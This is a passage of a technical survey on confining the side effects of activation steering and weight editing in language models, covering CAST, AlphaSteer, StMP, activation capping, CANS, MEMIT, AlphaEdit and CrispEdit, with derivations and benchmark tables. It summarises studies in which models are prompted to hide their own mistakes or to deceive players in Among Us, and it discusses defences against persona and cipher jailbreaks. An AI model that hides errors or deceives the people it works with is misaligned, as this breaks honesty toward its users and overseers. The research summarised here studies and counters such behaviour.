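An edit can leave the model's processing of unrelated text unchanged if the edit's size depends on the activation it is applied to. The methods below all need examples to define which text is unrelated, and most of their unintended damage occurs on text that those examples don't represent.

### A gate that steers only when a detector fires

A gate multiplies the steering vector by the output of a detector:

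$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v$$

In conditional activation steering (CAST), $g(h)$ is 1 if the activation is similar enough to a stored pattern, such as the typical activation for harmful prompts, and 0 otherwise. The edit is exactly zero when $g(h)$ is 0.

Even a fairly accurate gate can affect most answers. Suppose it checks each token separately and wrongly fires on 2% of tokens in ordinary text. In a 200-token answer, it wrongly steers about four tokens. If the errors are independent, the chance that it steers none is $0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$, so it steers at least one token in about 98% of answers. Reducing that to 2% of answers would require a false-positive rate of about 0.01% per token. One error can also change the rest of an answer, because later tokens depend on the earlier text and on the edited activation.

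Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If they all fall in the same 2% of answers, the gate steers every token of that 2% and leaves the other 98% intact. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, found an extreme case when they used CAST to make three models refuse harmful requests. All three scored zero on two sets of maths problems, where they had scored 44 to 96% without steering. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to CAST misclassifying maths problems as malicious prompts. Yet on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, CAST lowered the share of questions answered by only 2 to 6 percentage points. They were testing CAST as a rival to their own method, and choosing its threshold with some maths prompts in the reference data might have prevented the failure.

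*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) replaces the on-off decision with a probability. The method, DSAS, trains a classifier at each layer to distinguish text with the unwanted behaviour from a neutral control set. It then moves each token's activation part of the way to its steered position, in proportion to the classifier's output. This output is never exactly zero, so the edit shrinks on neutral text but doesn't vanish.

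A small edit to every token can do less damage than a full edit to a few. A soft gate that outputs 0.02 on every token applies the same average edit as a hard gate that wrongly fires on 2% of tokens. Under the quadratic formula, however, the soft gate does $0.02^2 = 0.0004$ of the full damage per token, while the hard gate averages 0.02, which is 50 times more. The soft gate loses this advantage when its classifier is confidently wrong. At a layer where the classifier can't separate the two sets, its output stays near 0.5 and every token receives about half the edit, so DSAS has an option to skip such layers.

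### Steering toward honesty token by token

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use one direction both to detect a problem and to correct it. They train a classifier on a model's honest and dishonest responses. It gives a direction $\hat v$ of length 1 and a boundary $m$. For each token they compute the projection $\rho = \hat v^\top h$ and leave the activation alone if $\rho \ge m$. Below the boundary, they compare two corrections:

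- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) adds $(s - \rho)\hat v$, which moves the projection to a fixed target $s$.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) adds $2\alpha(m - \rho)\hat v$, which reflects the projection across the boundary when $\alpha = 1$.

StTP moves borderline tokens much farther than StMP does. With $m = 0$, $s = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$, a token at $-0.1$ moves by 5.1 under StTP and by 0.2 under StMP. A token at $-3$ moves by 8 under StTP and by 6 under StMP.

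In the honesty tests, a system prompt told the model to hide a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. In the compassion tests, it told the model to be dismissive toward distressed users. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100. For each method, Herbster and colleagues chose the highest-scoring setting that kept the text coherent. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, including its accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with the same steering applied.

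| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Same vector on every token | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

Under honesty steering, StTP lowered MMLU accuracy more than uniform steering did. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to the many ordinary tokens that fall near or below the honesty boundary in this model. They had fitted the boundary to honest and dishonest responses, without any neutral text. StTP moved these tokens all the way to its target, which at the chosen setting was 36 standard deviations above the honest average (measured over whole-response averages, which vary less than single tokens). StMP uses the same boundary and misclassifies the same tokens, but it barely moves those close to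 the boundary. In a comparison of open-ended answers, a judge preferred the StMP-steered model to the unsteered one about 42% of the time, compared with about 9% for each of the other methods.

StMP also restored less honesty, so some of its advantage may come from steering more weakly. The gap was wider on Qwen3.6-27B, where StMP scored 54 and uniform steering scored 80. The results on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, are better evidence for StMP. It raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 75.5%, close to the 77.1% from uniform steering, with a much smaller loss on MMLU.

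When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens the model generated and left the prompt's activations unchanged, honesty scores reached only 38 to 42, so all three methods lost more than half their gain.

Collateral damage can also make an edit look more effective than it is. Herbster and colleagues steered the two impostors in a version of the game Among Us, where impostors win by deceiving the other players. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. They attribute the increase to the impostors' honesty rather than worse play, arguing that neither method measurably reduces capability. But StTP had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so the StMP result is more convincing.

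### A cap that acts only outside the normal range

Activation capping, introduced in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), limits how far an activation can drift in one direction. The axis $v$ is the average activation when a model answers as its usual assistant persona, minus the average when it fully plays other characters. Taking $v$ to have length 1, the edit is

$$h' = h - v\,\min(v^\top h - \tau,\; 0)$$

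where $\tau$ is the cap, here a minimum. With $\tau = 10$, a projection of 12 stays as it is, while a projection of 7 rises to exactly 10. The edit is zero at or above the cap and grows steadily below it, so a borderline error has little effect, as with StMP.

*The Assistant Axis* chooses $\tau$ from the projections of 912,000 responses, some from the usual persona and some from role-play. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. This value is close to the usual persona's average projection, so the cap also changes some ordinary responses. If their projections are spread evenly around the average, about half fall below the cap and are pushed, usually only slightly.

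Capping eight layers of Qwen3-32B or 16 layers of Llama-3.3-70B reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on four benchmarks. These jailbreaks tell the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. The benchmark results may be somewhat optimistic, because scores on the same benchmarks guided the choice of layers and cap. The benchmarks covered instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, but not fiction or harmless role-play, where a cap on persona seems most likely to interfere. The projection doesn't distinguish harmless characters from harmful ones. Playing an angel and playing a demon moved the model about equally far from its usual persona, but the demon led to more harmful answers.

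A cap set on one kind of text can also be wrong for another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured the usual persona of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Only English had an average projection above the English cap, so capping would edit typical answers in the other 30, with the largest changes in languages that have the least text on the web. The axis also differed between languages. Its cosine with the English axis was 0.911 for Spanish but 0.378 for Swahili.

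Yoo and colleagues measured these projections without applying the cap, so it is unknown how much harm the cap would do. Some of the extra push might help, since models comply with harmful requests more often in languages with less training text.

### A map that nearly vanishes on benign activations

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose, computes a separate steering vector for each activation by multiplying it by a matrix:

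$$h' = h + \lambda\,\tilde\Delta P h$$

The projection $P$ protects benign prompts. Sheng and colleagues collect activations from many such prompts as the columns of a matrix $H_b$ and find the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^\top$. No benign activation has a component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. The matrix $U$ has these zero-eigenvalue eigenvectors as its columns, so $P = UU^\top$ keeps only components along them, and $PH_b = 0$.

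They then fit $\tilde\Delta$ to activations $H_m$ from malicious prompts, so that $\tilde\Delta P H_m$ is close to a matrix $R$ whose columns are all the same refusal vector $r$. A penalty of weight $\alpha$ on the size of the map gives the closed form

$$\tilde\Delta = R H_m^\top P\,(P H_m H_m^\top P + \alpha P)^{+}$$

Because the columns of $R$ are identical, the complete map reduces to $\tilde\Delta P = r k^\top$ for some vector $k$, and the edit is $\lambda (k^\top h)\, r$. AlphaSteer therefore acts as a linear detector whose output sets the strength of an ordinary refusal vector. The edit is zero when $k^\top h = 0$.

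For example, suppose the benign activations are $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 2, 0)$ and the malicious one is $(2, 1, 4)$. Then $P$ keeps only the third coordinate and, ignoring the penalty, $k = (0, 0, \tfrac14)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the malicious activation receives all of $r$ and the two benign ones receive nothing. But an unfamiliar kind of benign prompt with activation $(2, 2, 2)$ receives half of $r$, and one with a negative third coordinate is pushed away from refusal.

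On real data, there may be no zero eigenvalues, because with enough prompts some activation has a component in almost every direction. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero, which leaves a small edit even on the benign prompts in $H_b$.

For each method, the next table shows the average share of jailbreak attacks it stopped and its average score for ordinary use. The ordinary-use score combines XSTest, open-ended instructions and the two maths tests.

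| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48% / 67.1 | 21% / 77.6 | 25% / 63.8 |
| Refusal vector on every input | 100% / 29.1 | 100% / 19.7 | 99% / 2.4 |
| CAST | 81% / 30.2 | 67% / 30.1 | 73% / 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 92% / 67.3 | 97% / 75.9 | 98% / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer preserved nearly all of the ordinary score while stopping most attacks. It did worst against Cipher attacks on Llama, stopping 63% of them, while the plain refusal vector stopped them all. Some of the Cipher prompts probably had too little in common with the malicious examples, along the directions that $P$ keeps, for AlphaSteer to push them strongly enough.

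Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that AlphaSteer can overfit small datasets because the number of values it learns grows with the square of the activation length. That count is misleading because, in the simpler form above, only the entries of $k$ matter for a fixed $r$. But $k$ still has several thousand entries, so overfitting is a reasonable concern with only a few hundred examples.

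### A budget for change on reference text

*CANS* (Capability-Preserving Neuron Steering; Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each MLP neuron's activation by its own constant $1 + \Delta_j$, without using a detector. A neuron here is one coordinate of the MLP's intermediate vector. The method sets the constants to change the target behaviour as much as possible while keeping estimated KL divergence over general text within a limit.

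Two numbers for each neuron determine the result. The benefit $g_j$ is the rate at which scaling the neuron raises the log-probability of chosen words, such as "unethical" in a refusal. (For unwanted words, the sign is reversed.) To find the sensitivity $F_j$, Wu and colleagues have the unedited model continue passages from Wikipedia, differentiate the log-probability of each continuation with respect to the neuron's scale, and average the squares. The problem is then

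$$\max_\Delta \sum_j g_j \Delta_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac12 \sum_j (F_j + \lambda)\Delta_j^2 \le \varepsilon$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents extreme changes. The solution is

$$\Delta_j = \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sum_k g_k^2/(F_k+\lambda)}}\;\frac{g_j}{F_j+\lambda}$$

This is the same trade-off as in FishBack, but with a fixed budget instead of a fixed effect, and with sensitivity averaged over reference text instead of computed for each input.

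Wu and colleagues build the constants into the MLP's weights, so the edit adds no computation when the model runs. The edit applies to every input, and it changes the MLP's output at every token unless the rescaled neurons are all inactive or the changes to their contributions cancel out. The budget limits only the average change on the reference text.

The next table compares CANS with a simpler version that chooses neurons by their benefit alone and scales them all equally. The capability change is the average change, in points, across tests of instruction following, reasoning and knowledge.

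| Behaviour and model | Rate before | Benefit only: rate, capability | CANS: rate, capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, Llama-3-8B | 14.0% | 1.3%, −8.6 | 1.0%, −3.6 |
| Harmful compliance, Qwen3-4B | 15.5% | 1.5%, −2.9 | 1.8%, −1.1 |
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 37.3% | 17.0%, −0.3 | 16.5%, +1.4 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 19.2% | 4.3%, −1.7 | 1.0%, +0.5 |
| False answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 3.3%, −4.3 | 0.8%, −0.1 |
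| False answers, Qwen3-4B | 32.5% | 30.0%, −0.4 | 29.8%, +0.1 |

CANS kept more capability in every row, although the comparison changes both the choice of neurons and how they are scaled. The fall in false answers on Llama-3.1 may be less of an improvement than it looks, because Wu et al. scored whether answers were true but not whether they were informative, and one of the phrases they promoted was "I don't know". You et al. had found that strong steering toward truthfulness could make most answers useless, and the CANS results don't rule this out.

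In one test, replacing the Wikipedia reference passages with instruction-following prompts gave similar results, even though instruction following was one of the abilities tested. This is encouraging, but an edit could still damage an ability that neither dataset uses. CANS also treats neurons as independent, so it can miss damage that appears only when several change together.

### Training a model to tolerate steering

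KL-then-steer, a method from 2024, first trains the model so that adding the steering vector has little effect on its predictions for benign prompts, as measured by KL divergence. Developers then steer the trained model in the usual way. The vector still changes the activations on every input, but the later layers learn to compensate for it on benign prompts. The method works only if they don't also compensate on harmful ones. This protection doesn't extend to benign prompts unlike those in training, and the training is itself an edit that could do damage.

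Later methods apply the same requirement to the edit and do not train the original weights. A second version of DSAS trains the gate and the steering map together. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained them only to remove the unwanted behaviour, the gate stayed almost fully open for all text, because nothing in the loss rewarded closing it. They therefore added a penalty for changing activations on the control set. This version can also replace the sigmoid with a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so that the edit can be exactly zero. CANS keeps the KL criterion but replaces training with a formula.

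### What each method needs

The methods differ considerably in the data and training they require.

| Method | Labelled examples | Reference data to protect | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Prompts that should and shouldn't trigger steering | The prompts that shouldn't | None, but a search for the threshold |
| DSAS | Text with and without the behaviour | Neutral control set | One small classifier per layer |
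| StTP and StMP | Paired responses from 50 scenarios | None | One small classifier, plus a search over layers |
| Activation capping | Role-play responses, graded by another model | Responses from the usual persona | None, but a search over layers and caps |
| AlphaSteer | Malicious prompts, and prompts the model refuses or answers | Benign prompts | None; closed-form solution |
| CANS | Responses with the key words marked (256 refusals for safety) | General text | None; gradients and a formula |
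| KL-then-steer | Examples for the steering vector | Benign prompts | Training of the model itself |

StTP's loss on MMLU shows the risk of having no reference data, and neutral prompts are easy to collect because they only need to be identified as neutral. For the gates, the cap and AlphaSteer, developers can also record how often and how strongly the edit acts on new text. They could then spot a gate that fires on most maths problems before grading any answers. This check doesn't help with CANS, because its constants are the same for every input.

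## Constraining a change to the weights

Steering can be turned on or off at each token, but a weight patch stays in place for every text the model processes, so developers have to decide what to protect before they make the patch. Early methods limited how much the weights could change. Later ones limited changes in a layer's output, and CrispEdit (2026) limits changes in the model's predictions.

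### Limits on the size of the change

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, wanted to train a model on new facts while keeping its average loss on all other facts within $\delta$ of the original value. Enforcing that condition during training takes too much computation, so they limited the weights instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(x_i;\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta - \theta_0\| \le \delta$$

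The $x_i$ are $m$ texts that state the new facts. The loss changes continuously with the weights, so a model close enough to $\theta_0$ should do about as well on everything else. Limiting the largest change to any single weight gave more stable results than limiting the Euclidean distance. Models trained without a limit learned the new facts but lost almost all accuracy on other facts, while those trained with a very small limit $\delta$ kept the old facts but didn't learn the new ones. Zhu and colleagues also described an alternative that requires more computation and uses the Fisher matrix to account for how sensitive the model is to each change.

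*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used this kind of limited fine-tuning as a baseline for its own editing method, ROME. After each training step, the baseline moved any weight outside its permitted range back to the edge of that range. ROME itself includes a KL penalty on changes to the model's predictions after a prompt such as "Michael Jordan is a". The aim is to change one fact about a subject without changing what kind of thing the model identifies it as. MEND, a method from 2021, trains a second network to produce weight changes and penalises KL divergence on unrelated text during that training.

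### A layer as a store of keys and values

ROME and its successors depend on a particular view of the MLP. An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W$. The vector that enters $W$ is the key $k$, and the vector that comes out is the value:

$$v = Wk$$

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the last token of the name, the key represents the subject. The value adds what the layer stores about him to the residual stream, and attention at later tokens can then use it to predict "basketball". Meng and colleagues tested which parts of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, matter most for recalling facts this way, and chose to edit the MLPs in layers 3 to 8.

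The comparison with a store has limits, because the entries aren't separate. A patch designed for one key usually also changes the values of any keys that overlap with it.

Some edits also conflict with each other. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) points out that the key depends only on the subject and the text before it. Edits to Michael Jordan's sport and birthplace therefore have nearly the same key but need different values.

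### The MEMIT update

Meng and colleagues' MEMIT method can insert thousands of facts at once. For each fact, it uses gradient descent to find a change to the residual stream that makes the model give the new answer. It then computes a patch that produces this change from the subject's key.

To derive the patch, let the columns of $K_0$ and $M_0$ be the old keys and values, and those of $K_1$ and $M_1$ the new ones. Meng and colleagues assume that training left the original matrix $W_0$ at the least-squares solution for the old pairs, which means that

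$$W_0 K_0 K_0^\top = M_0 K_0^\top$$

The patch $\Delta$ should minimise the total squared error on old and new pairs:

$$\|(W_0 + \Delta)K_0 - M_0\|^2 + \|(W_0 + \Delta)K_1 - M_1\|^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is zero:

$$(W_0 + \Delta)(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = M_0K_0^\top + M_1K_1^\top$$

Subtracting the equation for the old pairs removes $M_0$. With $R = M_1 - W_0K_1$ for the missing part of each new value and $C_0 = K_0K_0^\top$, the result is

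$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The formula doesn't require the old values, which is essential because nobody has a list of what a layer stores. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) restates this derivation with the same assumption about $W_0$. The assumption is doubtful, since training minimises errors in next-token prediction rather than errors in these values. But the formula also has a justification that doesn't need it. The same $\Delta$ minimises

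$$\|(W_0 + \Delta)K_1 - M_1\|^2 + \|\Delta K_0\|^2$$

and $\|\Delta K_0\|^2$ is simply the squared change in the layer's output on the old keys.

ROME uses the same penalty but inserts one fact at a time and requires the new key to produce exactly the new value. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) gives its solution, which for a new key $k$ and a required change $r$ is

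$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C_0^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C_0^{-1}k}$$

This has the same form as FishBack's formula for the least disruptive activation edit, with $C_0$ in place of the curvature matrix. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that MEMIT differs from ROME mainly by replacing ROME's exact requirement with a squared error. MEMIT can therefore leave a new fact partly unlearned if learning it fully would disturb the old keys too much.

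MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, partly because Zhu and colleagues had found that smaller weight changes were safer. With six layers, the target for the first is a sixth of the required change, the target for the second is a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last, where the target is the whole remainder. Each patch alters the keys in later layers, so MEMIT recomputes the keys before patching the next layer.

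### What the old-key covariance protects

Meng and colleagues can't observe the original $K_0$ either, so they estimate $C_0$ from the keys that appear when the model reads a sample of text:

$$C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$$

The penalty is $\lambda$ times the average squared change in the layer's output over the sample, where $\lambda$ is typically 15,000. Like COAST's matrix $\Sigma$, it gives the most protection to the directions that ordinary text uses most, so a fact whose key lies mainly along rare directions gets little protection. The penalty is also the same for all changes of the same size in the layer's output, even though some may not affect later layers.

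In one test, Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J with MEMIT. The model then gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they inserted the facts one at a time with ROME, the model gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%. The unrelated facts came from the same question-answering dataset as the edits, so the test shows little about the effect on other abilities, such as arithmetic.

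### AlphaEdit's projection

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, argue that repeated edits with methods such as MEMIT ruin a model because the penalty gives old knowledge too little protection. They replace it with a null-space projection $P$, the same device that AlphaSteer later used for activations, so the patch doesn't change the layer's output on the old keys. For the first batch of edits, their solution is

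$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^\top P\,(K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on the size of the patch. For later batches, another term protects the facts that earlier edits stored.

Protecting a key exactly can require a very large patch. Suppose each key has two coordinates and the layer has a single output, so a patch is a row of two numbers. The output for the protected key $(1, 0)$ must stay the same, while the output for the new key $(1, 0.1)$ must rise by 1. The projection allows the patch to act only through the second coordinate, which is just 0.1 for the new key, so the patch must be $(0, 10)$.

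The table compares the smallest patch that makes the edit with this patch, computed without AlphaEdit's size penalty. The middle row shows MEMIT's compromise when $C_0$ has diagonal entries 1 and 0.01, so ordinary keys are typically much smaller in the second coordinate than in the first.

| Method | Patch | Change for new key (1, 0.1) | Change for protected key (1, 0) | Change for another key (0, 1) |
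|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest patch | (0.99, 0.10) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| MEMIT | (0.33, 3.33) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| Null-space projection | (0, 10) | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The projected patch is about ten times as long as the smallest one. It doesn't change the output for the protected key, but it changes the output for the unprotected key $(0, 1)$ about 100 times as much as the smallest patch does.

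AlphaEdit's size penalty prevents such a large patch but also weakens the edit. In this example, a penalty with weight 1 reduces the gain from 10 to about 0.1, so the new key gets only 1% of the intended change. The tradeoff is less severe when more of the new key lies outside the protected directions.

### How well the projection protects real models

Fang and colleagues estimate the old keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. As in AlphaSteer, the projection has to treat small eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^\top$ as zero, in this case those below 0.01. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) note in *BetaEdit* that this matrix is typically full rank. Its true null space then contains only the zero patch, so every useful edit slightly changes the output on the old keys. In their tests on Llama-3-8B, these changes grew over repeated edits and were often larger with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT. Their method keeps the projection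 but restores MEMIT's penalty for changing the output on the old keys.

Even a perfect projection protects keys rather than facts, so it leaves the model's answer to a prompt exactly unchanged only if it protects the prompt's key at every token in every edited layer.

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The edits came from CounterFact, a dataset that replaces true facts with false ones. After AlphaEdit, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% after MEMIT. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, the score was 89.5% before editing, 67.9% after AlphaEdit and 51.6% after MEMIT. AlphaEdit may have lost these 20 or so points because the keys for similar subjects overlap with the new keys in directions that the projection leaves open.

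Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores, at 99.3% for the new answers and 69.0% for similar subjects. But the edited models often wrote incoherent text, which those scores don't measure because they only compare the probabilities of given answers. Suresh and Hariharan found a fault in the code that generates text, and correcting it helped the unedited models but not the edited ones. They couldn't tell whether the remaining problem came from the editing or from another fault in the code.

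The method also worked less well on some newer models. On Gemma-2-2B, edits succeeded in 45% of cases and the score for similar subjects fell from 86% to 55%, but on Qwen2.5-3B, edits succeeded in 99.8% of cases and the score fell from 84% to 80%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the cause is an extra normalisation step in Gemma, which rescales the MLP's output before it is added to the residual stream. This could explain why the new values don't have the intended effect, but it doesn't explain a failure of protection, because normalising an unchanged output gives an unchanged result.

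### How CrispEdit measures damage

CrispEdit returns to the goal that Zhu and colleagues had found too expensive to enforce directly. Ikram and colleagues start from the problem

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}(\theta),\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}(\theta_0)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}$ is the loss on a reference dataset that stands in for the abilities they want to keep, and $d$ measures how far the edit has moved the model on that data.

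The obvious choice for $d$ is the difference between the two losses. The original model is usually not at a minimum of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}$, because developers tend to stop training a language model before it reaches a minimum and the reference data differ from the training data. A small edit therefore usually has a nonzero first-order effect, so a quadratic formula alone doesn't describe the damage.

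Ikram and colleagues therefore use a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the first-order effect. If $z_0$ and $z$ are the token scores before and after the edit, and $\ell$ is the loss, it is

$$D(z, z_0) = \ell(z) - \ell(z_0) - \nabla\ell(z_0)^\top(z - z_0)$$

For the usual cross-entropy loss, this equals the KL divergence from the original prediction to the edited one. The loss is $\ell(z) = \ln\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$, where $y$ is the correct token. The term $z_y$ is linear in $z$, so it cancels, and the result does not depend on which token was correct.

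In the earlier example, an edit lowers the model's probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6. The loss rises by 0.405 if the reference text continues with "yes", but falls by 1.386 if it continues with "no", as though the edit had improved the model. The Bregman divergence is 0.226 nats in both cases.

For a small edit, the average divergence over the reference data is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_0)^\top G\,(\theta - \theta_0), \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[J^\top H J]$$

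This is the same quadratic penalty as before, but the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is now taken over weights instead of activations, so $J$ gives the effect of each weight on the token scores.

### Making the calculation small enough

$G$ is far too large to store. The second MLP matrix in one layer of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or about 59 million weights, so the part of $G$ for that matrix alone would have about 3.4 quadrillion entries.

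Ikram and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's part of $G$ with two much smaller matrices:

$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[kk^\top], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

The vector $k$ is the input to the weight matrix, and $g$ is the gradient of a predicted token's log-probability with respect to the layer's output. The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For the layer above, $A$ and $S$ together have about 222 million entries.

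$A$ is the same kind of matrix as MEMIT's old-key covariance. Under this approximation, CrispEdit's measure for a patch $\Delta$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(\Delta^\top S \Delta A)$, where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If $S$ were the identity matrix, this would be MEMIT's penalty up to a constant factor. $S$ adds information about which changes in the layer's output affect the model's predictions. The approximation can be inaccurate because it multiplies two separate averages, which loses any connection between particular inputs and the sensitivity of the output.

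The eigenvalues of $A \otimes S$ are the products of the eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$. Suppose $A$ has eigenvalues 100 and 1, for a common and a rare input direction, and $S$ has eigenvalues 10 and 0.01. The four products are:

| | Common input | Rare input |
|---|---|---|
| Output direction that affects predictions | 1,000 | 10 |
| Output direction that hardly does | 1 | 0.01 |

CrispEdit removes the directions with the largest products until the removed directions account for a chosen share $\gamma$ of the total. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it removes only the direction whose product is 1,000. A projection based only on the inputs would have to remove the whole left column to protect the common input direction. CrispEdit can still change the response to common inputs, as long as the change hardly affects predictions.

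It applies this rule to the gradient $Q$ of the edit loss at every training step:

$$Q_{\text{proj}} = U_S\big((U_S^\top Q\, U_A) \odot M\big)U_A^\top$$

The columns of $U_A$ and $U_S$ are the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$. The formula rotates the gradient into these directions, multiplies each entry by a 1 or 0 from the mask $M$, and rotates the result back.

This procedure doesn't enforce the original limit $\varepsilon$. The remaining directions have low but usually nonzero curvature, and the projection doesn't limit how far the weights can move along them. A long enough training run could still do a lot of damage, so CrispEdit also depends on early stopping.

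### What the null-space proof implies

Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, the null space of the reference activations lies inside the null space of $G$. If a patch $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta k = 0$ for every reference input $k$, the layer's output doesn't change on any of them. The model's predictions therefore don't change either, so the patch lies in the null space of $G$. In principle, CrispEdit can make every patch that an exact version of AlphaEdit could make with the same reference data, and possibly more.

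In a summary, the paper calls AlphaEdit's space a strict subset of the other, but the proof allows the two to be equal. They are equal if every change in the layer's output has some effect on the predictions. The FishBack measurements suggest that this may hold in GPT-2 Small, where the smallest eigenvalues of the activation curvature matrix were tiny but not zero. If the activations also span every direction, as Liu and colleagues found they typically do, both null spaces contain only the zero patch.

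The practical difference therefore depends on the approximate null spaces, which the proof doesn't cover. Among the exact null spaces, a patch that is zero on the reference activations preserves the predictions there however large it is, whereas a patch with zero curvature preserves them only to second order, so a large one could still change them.

An experiment on a small image classifier provides more direct evidence for using curvature. Ikram and colleagues trained the network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it to recognise clothes while trying to preserve its accuracy on digits. The network was small enough for them to compute the curvature without K-FAC. Projections based on curvature gave a better trade-off between the two tasks than a projection based on activations, and the results with K-FAC came close to those with the more exact calculations.

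### Three thousand edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct

The largest comparison used 3,000 facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. Ikram and colleagues had each edited model write its answers, and another language model judged whether they were correct. They asked each question twice, once after a short instruction to answer it and once on its own. They then tested the models on MMLU for academic knowledge, GSM8K for school arithmetic and IFEval for following instructions. All figures in the table are percentages.

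| Method | Edit success with instruction | Edit success without | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuning with activation projection (Adam-NSCL) | 16.6 | 1.9 | 69.2 | 39.5 | 29.6 |
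| Fine-tuning one carefully chosen layer (LocBF-FT) | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 70.1 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 67.9 |

MEMIT destroyed the model's abilities, including its ability to state the new facts. Plain fine-tuning left the MMLU score almost unchanged but lowered the GSM8K score by nearly a third. MMLU is multiple-choice, so it can miss damage to the model's ability to write out a solution, which GSM8K requires. Fine-tuning also made some answers repeat endlessly, as when the model was asked about the status of a bird and kept writing "endangered species". Such damage also lowers edit success, so preserving the model's other abilities can make an edit work better.

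CrispEdit kept all three scores close to their original values. Its higher GSM8K score isn't evidence of an improvement, since the test used 200 questions and had a standard error of about three points.

Fine-tuning one chosen layer preserved these abilities as well as CrispEdit did, without any curvature calculation. But CrispEdit's edits succeeded more often, especially when the question came without an instruction. The gap widened with 10,000 edits, where edit success with the instruction was 77.4% for CrispEdit and 53.5% for single-layer fine-tuning.

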